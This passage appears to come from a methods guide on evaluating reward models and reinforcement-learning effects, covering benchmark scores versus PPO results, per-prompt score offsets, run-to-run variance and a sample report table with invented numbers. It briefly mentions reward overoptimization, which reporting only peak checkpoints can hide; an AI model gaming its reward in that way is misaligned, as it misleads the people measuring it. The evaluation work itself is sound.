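The benchmark was a weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, and those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 led to similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score. The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which leaves out any decline after the peak. A reward model that causes severe overoptimization later in training could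 therefore look as good as one that doesn't.

These benchmarks mostly compare answers to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined what happens when a developer ranks answers to different prompts on one scale, for example to keep the best 30 percent of a dataset for training. They adjusted each answer's score by subtracting the reward model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This does not change which answer best-of-N selection picks. But for all six main reward models, it lowered the average helpfulness of the kept answers on their main dataset, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Before the subtraction, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

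They found the same conflict when they trained their own reward models. Models that learned each prompt's average rating ranked answers within a prompt correctly 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for models that did not learn it. Yet the more accurate models kept answers that people had rated about 0.12 points lower.

If the gold model adds a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, the constant cancels out of the measured effect for that prompt. It does not cancel when an evaluator compares scores between prompts, as she does when she lists the lowest-scoring prompts or calculates the share of answers that score below a threshold. Before reporting either result, she should check the gold model against outside ratings of answers to different prompts.

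### What to report

Everything so far concerns one optimized model. If the evaluator wants to describe a training method, differences between training runs add to the variance. Suppose the average effect varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.03. A test with 10,000 prompts and one pair each has a standard error of 0.007 for the tested model, but about 0.031 for the method. More prompts would hardly reduce the larger figure, while repeating the test on five separately trained models would cut it to about 0.014. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five models under each condition and resampled both prompts and training runs to calculate their main confidence intervals, which is a good example to follow.

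A report on a chatbot for students might contain the following, with invented numbers:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 questions drawn at random from one month of traffic, at most one per student |
| Reference point | the model before reinforcement learning, on the same questions, with the peak during training given separately |
| Average effect | pass rate up 4 points (standard error 1.2, including differences between training runs) |
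| Spread | true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, and about 2 percent of questions lose more than 10 points, estimated from 1,000 questions with 100 pairs each |
| Worst groups | questions about financial aid, 1 percent of traffic and named in advance, down 12 points (standard error 2.3) |
| Failures not seen | no dangerous advice in 3,000 independent answers, for an upper limit of about 0.1 percent |
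| Independently trained systems | three training runs with one reward model, with average effects of +2, +4 and +6 points |

With these details, a developer writing a safety case for a different setting can recalculate the average. If questions about financial aid made up 20 percent of a school's traffic instead of 1 percent, the same effects would give an average gain of about 0.9 points instead of 4.
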